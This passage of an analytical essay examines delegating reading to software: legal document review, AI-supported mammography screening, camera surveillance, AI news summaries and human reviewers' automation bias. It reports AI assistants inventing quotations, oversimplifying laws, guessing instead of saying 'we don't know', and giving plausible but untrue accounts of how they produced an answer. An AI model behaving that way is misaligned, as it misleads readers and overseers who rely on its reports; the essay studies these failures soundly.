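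Language models, which have recently come into use for this work, can classify documents from written instructions without first learning from thousands of lawyers' decisions. The law firm Redgrave tested one on 45,004 documents from an archive of the opioid industry and reported a recall of 87.7 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for an older review process based on machine learning. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyses the data and argues that the comparison was unfair. Junior lawyers had the final say on each document in the older process, whereas nobody overruled the language model. The lawyers rejected 34 per cent of the documents that the expert considered responsive, which limited recall to about two-thirds however good the software was.

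When the lawyers had the final say in both cases, recall was 64 per cent with the older software and 59.5 per cent with the language model. When the software decided alone, the figures were 97.2 and 88 per cent. The 97.2 per cent is less impressive given that the older software passed about 34,000 of the 45,000 documents, while the precision figures imply that the language model passed less than a quarter. A fairer comparison is with a method that learned from 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions and then classified the rest by itself. It roughly matched the language model, and its users could choose the balance between recall and precision, whereas the language model offered only two usable settings.

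Cormack and Grossman developed that method, and Grossman was also the special master who helped to draw up the chicken protocol, so they have a stake in the results. They acknowledge that the study covers one case and one attempt at writing instructions, and that heavy press coverage of the opioid litigation may limit how far the results apply elsewhere. The sample was also small, as the expert found only 73 responsive documents among the 1,000 read. The language model found 64 of those 73, which gives the reported recall of 87.7 per cent, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere between 78 and 94 per cent.

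The study also shows that people can disagree about which documents are responsive. The expert rejected 61 per cent of the documents that the junior lawyers had marked as responsive. The expert and the lawyers agreed on about a third of the documents that either had marked. In earlier research that Cormack and Grossman cite, an archivist who judged the same documents twice did not fully agree with himself. A recall of 88 per cent therefore means that the software found 88 per cent of the documents that one particular person would have picked.

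### Cancers between screenings

In breast screening, a biopsy can establish whether a woman has cancer, and some missed cancers are discovered without an audit because the women fall ill. Doctors call a cancer that appears between a normal screening and the next one an interval cancer. They use "recall" to mean calling a woman back for more tests, and "sensitivity" for what the office measures as recall.

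European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and radiologists are scarce. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could identify which mammograms need a second reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022, to the usual double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to examine the images themselves before looking at the marks, and they made every final decision.

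Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported 44 per cent fewer readings with AI support (61,248) than without it (109,692). Radiologists found 338 cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among the 52,872 in the group without AI. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without.

Those figures didn't show whether women with low scores had cancers that a second reader would have caught. The researchers had to wait two years to find out. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gave the totals as 82 and 93, and announced "fewer missed cancer cases".

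The announcement is right about the count, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse, and did. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so a real increase of up to 18 per cent is possible.

Sensitivity did rise, from 73.8 per cent (262 / (262 + 93)) to 80.5 per cent (338 / (338 + 82)). The calculation is the same as the office's, with interval cancers counted as misses. Most of the increase comes from the 76 extra cancers that screening found, because there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 76 would probably have turned up at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have harmed anyone. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk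 ducts, which makes needless treatment less of a worry but doesn't rule it out.

The MASAI trial is strong evidence that a filter can safely save radiologists a great deal of reading. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the filter determined which ones got a second reading. The trial therefore doesn't show what would happen if nobody looked at the low-scoring images. It also tested only one brand of software on one make of machine in Sweden.

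A good average can also hide a weakness. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the other group. The difference may well be due to chance, but lobular cancers are the obvious place to look for such a weakness.

Another reason to look beyond the cancers that screening finds comes from a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, which ran an old and a new version of the same software on past examinations. The old version, used in MASAI, gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and the new version gave it to 93.5 per cent. The figures for interval cancers were 45.0 and 44.5 per cent. A hospital that checked the update only against cancers its own radiologists had caught would see a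 clear improvement, although the software was no better at flagging the cancers they had missed. One encouraging result is that both versions gave the top score to nearly half of the interval cancers at a screening where the radiologists had seen nothing wrong.

### Watching the cameras

Surveillance cameras produce far more footage than people can watch, and what operators miss is rarely discovered. Macnish reports that eight operators in Glasgow had about 50 screens each in 2007, and that one person in Worcester later watched up to 100. Operators have to filter somehow, and they get bored. In a British study from the mid-1990s, teenagers made up 39 per cent of the people operators singled out, and 65 per cent of those singled out for no obvious reason, but only 18 per cent of the resulting arrests. Macnish warns that the study is old and followed only 25 operators. There were also just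 12 arrests, too few to make the 18 per cent figure reliable. Still, the study is a reminder that people working without software also have blind spots.

He doesn't think full automation would cure them. Software that sounds an alarm when someone bends down beside a car can't tell a thief from a person tying a shoelace. Programmers can also build in a bias without meaning to. Suppose software uses people's movements to judge who is together, and then decides whether a bag is unattended. Average walking speed is 65 metres a minute in Riyadh and 84 in Canada, and people from different countries also keep different distances from each other. Software based on the movements of Western crowds might fail to recognise a group of non-Western travellers and treat a bag that someone left with a friend as a threat.

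Macnish therefore prefers partial automation, in which the computer filters and a person decides. He distinguishes a "blinkered" operator, who sees only the screens the computer selects, from an "unblinkered" one, who gets the alerts but can still look anywhere. Blinkering protects privacy, because an operator can't follow an ex-girlfriend into a shop if the computer never shows her to him. It also reduces the influence of his prejudices. But it makes him depend on software that recognises only a few kinds of behaviour. Macnish therefore favours the unblinkered version for now, though he expects blinkering to become the better choice in most cases as the software improves.

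Recognition software has improved a lot since 2012, so his own argument might now favour blinkering. But operators can't tell from the alerts alone whether the software is good enough. Somebody has to watch a random sample of the footage it didn't flag. An unblinkered operator sees some of that footage anyway, but he will look where he expects trouble, and he may stop looking if he comes to trust the alerts. A random sample would be a better check, but most of the people in it would be innocent, so watching it would reduce the privacy that blinkering protects. That loss seems acceptable if the sample is a few hours of stored footage, with faces blurred where possible.

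Control room staff also have to know what they are looking for. Macnish discusses SPOT, an American programme that trained airport officers to notice passengers whose behaviour suggested fear or deception. Between 2004 and 2008 it led to 14,104 interviews and 1,083 arrests, none of them for terrorism, while at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots passed through airports where it operated. Critics called it a failure, but Macnish replies that this depends on whom it was meant to catch. A terrorist flying to visit his mother may have nothing to hide that day, so a programme meant to stop people about to blow up a plane hasn't failed by letting him through. The agency had described the programme's purpose so loosely that nobody could count how many people it had missed.

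### Keeping control of the selection

People who let a machine choose what they read can keep effective control only if they can discover what it misses and change the filter in response. Both depend on a definition of what the filter should find. Swedish doctors have a clear definition, and a cancer registry through which they eventually learn about many of the women whose cancers they missed. Lawyers have a vaguer definition and no registry, so they sample what the filter rejected, and an opponent with money at stake checks their work. Someone scrolling through a social media feed usually has none of these things.

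Waiting for outcomes takes little effort, but it is slow. The final MASAI results came nearly five years after the first woman joined the trial, and by then the manufacturer had a newer version of the software. Hospitals that now install the newer version are relying partly on evidence about the older one, so they need to keep counting interval cancers. The office may not be able to wait that long, and some of its misses may never be discovered.

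An audit gives an answer sooner, but it takes 15 hours a day, a quarter of the ten readers' time. They would read 900 of the filter's selections instead of 1,200, and probably miss a few important reports, to make time for 300 others that are almost certainly worthless. The audit is the obvious thing to drop on a busy day. If the office keeps dropping it, the head can still change the cut-off whenever she likes, but she has only the readers' complaints to help her decide which way to move it.

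## What changes when a machine writes the summary?

The filter still passes 1,200 reports a day, about 857,000 words, which is far too much for the head of the office to read. So she asks a language model to write her a one-page briefing every morning.

Software that summarizes many documents retrieves material, selects points from it, compresses them and phrases the result. A single model may do every step after retrieval at once, but each step can add its own kind of error.

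A chatbot can't use a document that its search misses, except for anything the model picked up in training. City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources* describes a study by IPPR, a British think tank, which put current affairs questions to four AI tools. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini did not cite the BBC once, although it is the most widely used news source in Britain. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results, cited it in 52.5 per cent of responses. The difference may have more to do with contracts than with quality, because some publishers license their articles to AI firms and others try to block them. Someone reading an answer from ChatGPT has no reason to notice that the BBC is missing.

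A summary can leave out an important point even when the search has found it. Suppose 40 reports describe late deliveries and one mentions a cracked pressure valve. If the model favours the most frequent topics, the briefing will open with the deliveries and may not mention the valve at all.

Compression tends to remove qualifications. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, gives examples. When the BBC asked about a change in the law on disposable vapes, Gemini answered that buying them would become illegal, but the ban covered only sale and supply. Perplexity, an AI search tool, said that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but Czech law doesn't regulate it. Both answers oversimplify the law, and either could lead a reader to make a bad decision.

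The wording can also introduce claims that no source contains. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text, and the most likely text usually matches the sources, but not always. Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham included a quote from the city council that the BBC could not find anywhere. It also misquoted a union leader, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", which is milder and so slants the account slightly. Whoever runs a model could also slant its wording on purpose.

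### What the reader no longer sees

Suppose a report says, "Press 4 running warm again. Could be the new sensor," and the briefing summarises it as "Press 4 is overheating." Someone who reads the original learns that this has happened before and that the sensor may be faulty. She may also know that the sender complains about every machine. The head, who has only the briefing, may shut down a working press.

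The readers of the filtered reports could recognise a false alarm and mark it as one, but the head doesn't know whether a sentence in her briefing is true. She can only mark it as useful or useless, so a model that learned from her marks might get better at writing sentences she likes without becoming more accurate.

A reader can catch a few errors from the text alone. In May 2025, Microsoft's Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. Without the date, the answer would have looked fine to anyone who had missed the news.

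A briefing has one large advantage over the filter, because the model can draw on all 10,000 reports. Imagine that 12 factories each report one failed valve from the same supplier. No single report looks important, so the filter rejects them all. Even if ten people split all the reports at random, each would see only one or two of the 12. A model that processed the 12 together might well include the pattern in the briefing.

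### Summaries of summaries

The day's 10,000 reports contain about 7.1 million words, more than most models can process at once. Software can handle them by summarising the reports in batches and then summarising the summaries. Organisations did the same long before computers. An army still condenses a battalion's reports into a paragraph for the division and perhaps a line for the general.

Suppose the reports contain 100 important points, and each layer independently keeps 90 per cent of the points that reach it. The first layer keeps 90, the second 81 and the third about 73. For 90 to remain after three layers, each layer would have to keep about 96.5 per cent. If the office runs its filter before these layers, with a recall of 90 per cent, about 66 of the 100 points reach the head.

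The layers are unlikely to be independent, though. If the same model writes all three and always drops the same kind of point, most of the loss happens in the first layer and the final figure could be close to 90. The figure could also be lower than 73. If the first summary turns "pressure valve cracked, crew evacuated" into "equipment fault at the northern plant", the next summary is more likely to leave out the incident, because the details that showed how serious it was are gone.

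How the software divides the reports also matters. If each batch covers one factory, the failed valve is a minor item in 12 separate summaries, and all 12 may omit it. If they do, no later layer of summaries can show that the valves came from the same supplier. Grouping the reports by component would put the 12 failures side by side, but might hide that one factory has trouble with everything.

The briefing's length may matter more than any of this. If each point takes 25 words, a 500-word page holds 20 points, so even a perfect model has to leave out 80 of the 100. At an average reading speed, the head can read that page in about two minutes and a 2,500-word briefing with all 100 points in between ten and eleven. She could ask for the longer briefing and get the other 80 points with less than nine more minutes of reading.

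Layers of summary can add material as well as remove it. ChatGPT attributed the phrase "stupid trade war" to Justin Trudeau, then the Canadian prime minister. According to Radio-Canada's evaluator, he had actually called it "a very stupid thing to do", and the mistake probably came from several news outlets' reports that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war. If so, journalists paraphrased him fairly and the model then put quotation marks around their paraphrase, so two small changes produced a false quotation.

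Tracing a claim back through a chain of sources can be hard. In one answer about Elon Musk, Gemini attributed a claim to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled article in *Le Monde*.

### How often news answers go wrong

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in late May and early June 2025. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a point of view that the cited source does not contain).

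They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. The sourcing figure covers answers that cited no source and answers that made claims their sources did not support.

Gemini accounts for much of the 45 per cent total reported in the headlines. The journalists found a significant issue in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with about 34 per cent for the other three assistants combined. Accuracy problems were about equally common in all four, affecting between 18 and 22 per cent of answers. One in five is therefore a better guide than 45 per cent to how often an answer will mislead a reader about the facts.

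Not counting sourcing problems, 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. The toll had kept changing, and assistants often combined articles from different dates. An overloaded office is more likely to need a briefing on something like the earthquake.

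The assistants also rarely declined to answer, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions across the shared set and those that broadcasters added for their own countries. One BBC evaluator complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when the right answer was "we don't know". The EBU and BBC cite OpenAI research suggesting that models guess because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

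An earlier BBC study allows a rough comparison over time. In the BBC evaluations alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 per cent of 362 answers in the first round to 37 per cent of 237 about six months later. This drop is too large to be explained by chance alone, and it is more impressive because the first round used paid versions of at least some of the assistants. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

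Public broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because they compete with the assistants for audiences, and they used the report to call for more control over how AI companies use their work. Asking for a particular broadcaster's sources may also have made sourcing errors more likely than an ordinary question would. However, the examples are detailed enough for outsiders to check, and an invented quotation is a serious fault regardless of who reports it.

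The results are also getting old. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o at the time, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that the Polish readership research body PBC repeated the test and presented similar results in January 2026. The EBU was still quoting the 45 per cent figure at a United Nations event that July, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Current models may do considerably better, but measuring by how much would require a new test of the same size.

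### Compared with whom?

The study did not have journalists rate human-written summaries in the same way. An evaluator from a rival newsroom checking 2,709 of those for context and sourcing would certainly have found significant issues in some, but we don't know how many. The 45 per cent figure therefore shows that the assistants fell short of a professional standard, but not that they did worse than the people who might otherwise have done the work.

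People also leave out a great deal when they summarize. A newspaper's front page omits nearly everything that happened the day before. An aide who knows that a minister dislikes bad news may put it on the last page. In the review of opioid documents, junior lawyers rejected about a third of what the expert wanted. A fair comparison would give a model and an experienced aide the same documents, hide who wrote which summary, and count the omissions and false statements against a list drawn up in advance.

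Even if the aides and the model scored the same, their errors would have different effects. Ten aides have different habits, so one may include what another leaves out. Karl Deutsch wanted organisations to keep this redundancy. If ten offices use the same model with the same instructions, they may all miss the same thing, though whoever finds the fault can correct it for all ten at once.

The head can also ask an aide why a point is missing. The aide may remember reading it and thinking it unimportant, and the head then learns something about the aide's judgement. If she asks the model, it generates a plausible explanation that may not match how it produced the briefing. But the model can search the reports again in seconds and answer repeated follow-up questions, which a tired aide may be reluctant to do.

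When an aide does careless work, the writing often looks careless too. The Georgian broadcaster GPB noted that answers from ChatGPT and Gemini had the tone and structure of polished news articles, whether or not anything supported them. Readers who have learned to distrust muddled prose get no warning when such an answer is made up.

Most people have no aide. Someone who would otherwise have seen only a headline may well understand a story better after reading a mostly accurate answer about it. But the head of the office has staff who could write the briefing, and she will act on it.

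### Who gets news this way, and who opens the sources?

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. In the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), based on surveys in 48 markets, 10 per cent of people used AI chatbots for news, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Use did not increase in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. The report's chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) adds that only 1 per cent call AI their main source of news. Of those who use chatbots for news, 34 per cent ask them for summaries.

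Far more people read machine-written accounts without going to a chatbot. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a survey in nine countries in which 57 per cent of respondents had seen AI-generated answers in search results during the previous week. Such answers may partly explain why other surveys give higher figures for news than the Reuters Institute's chapter, which counts only standalone chatbots. An Ofcom survey, for example, found that one in five Britons use AI to access news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*).

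Felix Simon found that 72 per cent of people who use AI for news say they trust it. But while 64 per cent cited faster and easier answers as a reason for using AI, only 21 per cent said they got more reliable information from it than elsewhere.

A link to the original lets readers go back to the sources, if they use it. The Reuters Institute reports that 4 per cent of people in 27 markets always or often click through from a chatbot to the underlying news story, compared with 19 per cent from search engines. The 4 per cent is a share of everyone surveyed, only 9 per cent of whom used chatbots for news. Among those users, the share who always or often click through is therefore about four in nine, or between 37 and 53 per cent allowing for rounding.

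That figure is probably too high for most readers. People who get news from chatbots tend to be unusually interested in news, and survey respondents like to appear diligent. Among ChatGPT users in general, only one in four say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), a comment piece in a trade magazine for publishers. IPPR claims that people are about half as likely to visit a news site when Google shows an AI Overview.

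Chatbot users who click a link are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. They may check the claims that surprise them and accept the rest. They would then catch an absurd error about the pope, but not a plausible one about the law on vapes. A link leads only to a source that the system cited, so clicking it can't reveal a document that the search missed.

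### When the summary comes first

Opening the sources afterwards may not undo the summary's effect. In *Who's Sense is This?*, Cheng and Houben (2026) discuss "sensemaking", the process of gradually working out what a mass of information means. People's understanding is vague early on, and if a model offers a clear interpretation at that stage, they may concentrate on it before considering any others.

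In one example, a model is used in a criminal investigation. It connects some clues into a story by filling the gaps with assumptions, then presents the story in a diagram that makes it look certain. The detectives look at the remaining evidence with that story in mind. They may read every document in the file and still be less likely to think of another suspect.

Cheng and Houben argue this but have not tested it. They extrapolate from research on people working together, in which seeing a colleague's insight too early carried a similar risk. A direct test would give two groups the same file and two equally accurate summaries that emphasise different suspects, then compare whom each group accuses. Until this is tested, an easy precaution is for the detectives to read part of the file and write down their own ideas before they look at the summary.

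The same precaution would help with public consultations, in which a government invites comments on a proposal. The British government has built an AI tool for summarising the replies. Suppose a ministry wants to ban wood-burning stoves and receives 20,000 written replies. A model proposes a list of themes, such as cost, health and enforcement, and officials edit it. The model then assigns each reply to one or more themes, counts the replies under each theme, and drafts a summary.

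Officials can check the assignments by classifying 500 replies themselves and comparing the results. If they agree with the model nine times out of ten, the ministry can be fairly confident that cost was a more common worry than enforcement, because a modest error rate has little effect on the results for large themes.

Suppose that 15 replies come from people in remote houses who have no other heating when the power fails. If the model's list has no theme for them, the model may put them under "cost". An official who edits the list sees nothing wrong with it, because every theme on it is real. A random sample of 500 replies has only about a 32 per cent chance of including any of the 15. Yet those replies might be the most useful in the consultation, since they identify a danger that an exemption could remove. The number of people who raise a point is weak evidence of whether it is a good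 one.

If officials read the sample before they see the model's themes, they are more likely to notice a reply that doesn't fit. They could also have the model list the replies that match its themes least well, and read all of those. Neither step guarantees they will find the 15, but they have almost no chance of finding them if they only approve the model's list of themes.

### Narrative in bulk

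Andrejevic expected automated responses to displace narrative accounts, but among the general public, accounts written by AI have so far spread faster than automated responses. In the survey that Felix Simon describes, 14 per cent had used an AI agent for a real task in the past week, far fewer than had seen AI answers in search results. Andrejevic was more interested in police forces and advertisers, though, and a survey of consumers is weak evidence about them.

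The cascade therefore needs another stage between automated processing and automated response, because software can now write a summary for a person to read, and that person can decide to go no further. This supports Svensson's view that the cascade is not inevitable. The extra stage also suits institutions that are legally barred from letting software act alone, or are afraid to, because they can automate most of the work and still have an official sign at the end.

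But an account written to get a manager's approval may help her act more than it helps her understand. If a briefing on 10,000 reports ends by recommending that she close a factory, she can approve the closure after reading for two minutes. Andrejevic's operationalism could persist even in a narrative, with the text giving her just enough reason to act.

His argument about framelessness, that any record leaves something out, holds up better, since a summary leaves out nearly everything. If two officials ask the same model about the same reports, one about costs and the other about safety, they will get different briefings, and each may believe she has read what the reports contain. Neither could tell from her own briefing that her question had shaped the answer, but they would at least learn this if they compared the two.

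## Can a human reviewer catch the machine's errors?

The head of the office could rely on the software more confidently if someone checked its work before anyone acted on it. Suppose the software also recommends an action for each report it flags, such as stopping a machine or sending an engineer, and nothing happens until one of the ten readers approves. According to step 5 of the argument, the readers will still lose effective control.

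The ten readers have 60 hours a day between them, so each of the 1,200 flagged reports gets three minutes. That is just long enough to read an average report once, with no time left to phone the factory or look anything up.

Now suppose the intake grows to 100,000 reports a day and the software flags the same share of them. The readers then have 12,000 recommendations to review. They can still refuse any recommendation, but they have only 18 seconds for each, enough to read about 71 words of a 714-word report.

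If 2 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, the original 1,200 contain 24 errors, and readers who catch 80 per cent of these miss about five. The 12,000 contain 240 errors, and if readers with 18 seconds for each recommendation catch only 20 per cent of the errors, they miss 192. The workload has grown tenfold and the number of missed errors fortyfold. I invented these catch rates for the example, but missed errors will always grow faster than the workload if readers catch a smaller share of errors when they hurry.

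People can also fail to use the time they have. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a promotion that Starbucks ran in South Korea in May 2026. On the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, the company advertised a tumbler it called a "tank", with a slogan that many people thought mocked the country's democracy movement. An AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some reportedly signed without opening the attachments, and none of them pointed out the historical problem. Somebody then reportedly added the slogan without submitting it for approval. More careful reviewers could have noticed the date, but they had no chance to reject the slogan.

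### Looking for rare errors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of the reviewer's problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), before office software could recommend anything. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers often automated a process because they considered the human operator unreliable, but they then left the operator to do whatever they could not automate. This usually included watching the automatic system and taking over if it failed.

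Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect rare faults, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

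A reviewer who checks 120 recommendations a day, 2 per cent of them wrong, sees two or three errors a day. If the software improves until only one in a thousand is wrong, she sees one error about every eight working days. By then she may be clicking "approve" without taking in what she is approving, much as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs without noticing the numbers.

The office is still better off with the improved software, which makes about 1.2 errors a day in 1,200 recommendations. Even if the readers missed every one, fewer errors would get through than before, when they caught 80 per cent of 24 and missed about 4.8 a day. The readers' fading attention matters most when one of the remaining errors could be very serious, because the office may be relying on a check that no longer works.

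Reading reports is also more varied than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply directly. But a dial moves when something changes. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can compensate for a fault, and so hide it, until the fault is too large to control. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A language model's errors are rarely obvious, because they read as fluently as its correct answers.

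### Losing track of the situation

Someone who runs a process by hand builds up a mental picture of it. Bainbridge noted that some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. They kept in mind mostly predictions and decisions about the plant rather than raw readings, and these took time to develop. An operator who only monitors the plant and suddenly has to take over must act on very little information.

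In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, which is software that gives advice based on stored knowledge. When the system failed, people with less awareness of the situation took longer to make decisions. How much control people had while the system was working strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was that people had gone from actively working things out to passively receiving the results.

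The finding concerns delay, which matters more to a pilot than to a clerk because an office can usually wait an hour while a reader catches up. But the same passivity could also make the reader's decisions worse. If she works through the reports herself, she may notice on Thursday that a complaint resembles two from earlier in the week. If she spends the week approving recommendations one at a time, she may never connect them, and she will know little about what has been happening when the software goes down on Friday.

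One possible remedy is to automate less. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels between full manual control and full automation, which researchers had proposed as a way to keep operators involved. In the office, the software could collect the relevant facts for each report and leave the reader to choose the action. She would probably understand the situation better, but choosing an action takes longer than approving one, and with 12,000 reports she has 18 seconds for each.

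### Accepting wrong advice

Some recent experiments measure automation bias by testing how readily people accept wrong advice from a chatbot.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten.

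In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly set it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Participants could ignore it and type any answer.

People who worked alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on only about half of the puzzles, but when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. Their average confidence in their answers was 77 out of 100, compared with 65 among people working alone. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot had given them more wrong answers.

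Shaw and Nave ran a second experiment with 485 people and gave about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those without a time limit got 20.4 per cent of the puzzles right when it was wrong and 80.0 per cent when it was right. With the time limit, the figures were 12.1 and 71.3 per cent. People with 30 seconds and a correct chatbot still did much better than people with unlimited time and no chatbot, who got 46.9 per cent right. So a rushed reader has good reason to use the software if it is usually right.

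These puzzles are an unusually hard test of a reviewer because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people were likely to think of themselves. A reviewer could more easily reject a recommendation to stop a press that the factory sold last year. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, and participants in the first experiment received no feedback that would have shown them this.

In a third experiment, the researchers offered rewards for correct answers and told people after each puzzle how they had done. This seems to have reduced people's reliance on the chatbot's wrong answers, but did not eliminate it. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's mistakes, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

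Shaw and Nave observed people stop reasoning and adopt the machine's answer as their own, and they call this "cognitive surrender". They present AI as "System 3", alongside fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). A summary for managers by Wharton Executive Education (2026) repeats their argument that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do.

The experiments don't show that people stopped thinking, because they measured only which answers people gave. Someone might have read the chatbot's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing. Seven puzzles also can't establish how much AI influences decisions in general. The results are still bad news for an office that expects its readers to catch errors, because a wrong recommendation, once accepted, does the same damage whether or not the reader thought about it.

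### Skills that nobody uses

A reviewer needs some of the skills that the software has replaced. Bainbridge pointed out that experienced operators may lose their expertise after a long time spent only monitoring a process. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual.

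She also worried that later operators would lack the experience of running a plant by hand, which the automated plants of her day relied on. In the office, a veteran reader may know from years of reading one factory's reports that "running warm" there means "overheating". A new recruit who only approves recommendations may never learn this, and the office might not notice until the veteran retires.

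Experiments usually last minutes or weeks, so they cannot measure a change that takes a generation, but they can test what happens when people lose access to an AI tool. In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, then lost it without warning for the last three. The others worked alone throughout. Chin and colleagues report that people who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 73 per cent for those who never had it. The AI users also gave up more often, and a similar experiment with reading comprehension found the same pattern.

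The researchers assigned the help at random, so it probably caused the difference. But people get better at fractions with practice, and those who worked alone had just practised on 12 problems. The people with AI help may have missed a chance to improve without losing any skill they already had. That distinction hardly matters for a new recruit, who never acquires the skill, but it matters more for a veteran, who might regain hers after a few unaided problems. The study can't settle this because it tested people on only three problems, straight after the help ended.

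Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for longer, over three sessions in four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, then judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

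The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session. Almost all of the decline came from fake news items rather than real ones.

Chin and colleagues cite this study as evidence that prolonged use of AI tools can significantly reduce people's ability to detect misinformation once the tools are gone. However, the 15-point decline comes from judgements made right after people used the chatbot. At the start of the week 4 session, before using it again, they scored only 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first session. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so this smaller drop could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependency or mental fatigue explains at least part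 of the larger drop, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI. Some participants may have got bored by the third session, or the later items may have been harder, since the researchers had only 49 items for the whole study. The study is therefore weak evidence of lasting skill loss. It also does not test reviewing, because the researchers removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong, so participants never had a mistake to catch.

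The study is stronger evidence against the hope that people learn a skill by watching a machine use it. After three sessions with a chatbot that explained its reasoning, participants were no better at judging news without it. Yet 18 of the 67 went from doubting the chatbot to trusting it, and some of them said it had taught them to identify fake news. An office that asked its readers whether the software was improving their judgement could get equally misleading answers.

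Evidence from medicine is closer to the office's situation because it concerns professionals who already had the skill. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to look for growths in the bowel. After the doctors had become used to AI that points out growths, they found fewer when they worked without it. This is consistent with skill loss, but the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in their patients or workload over the same period could also have lowered the detection rate. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive because they were used to getting help, and attention might return faster than a lost skill.

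Losing a skill to AI isn't always a problem, but it can be when people need that skill to check the AI's work. Chin and colleagues argue that the loss is acceptable if people and the tool can do more together than before. They point out that few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, and that buying matches has made people better at lighting fires. Anyone can see whether a match has lit, but someone reading software's recommendation to stop a machine may need to understand the machine to know whether the recommendation is right.

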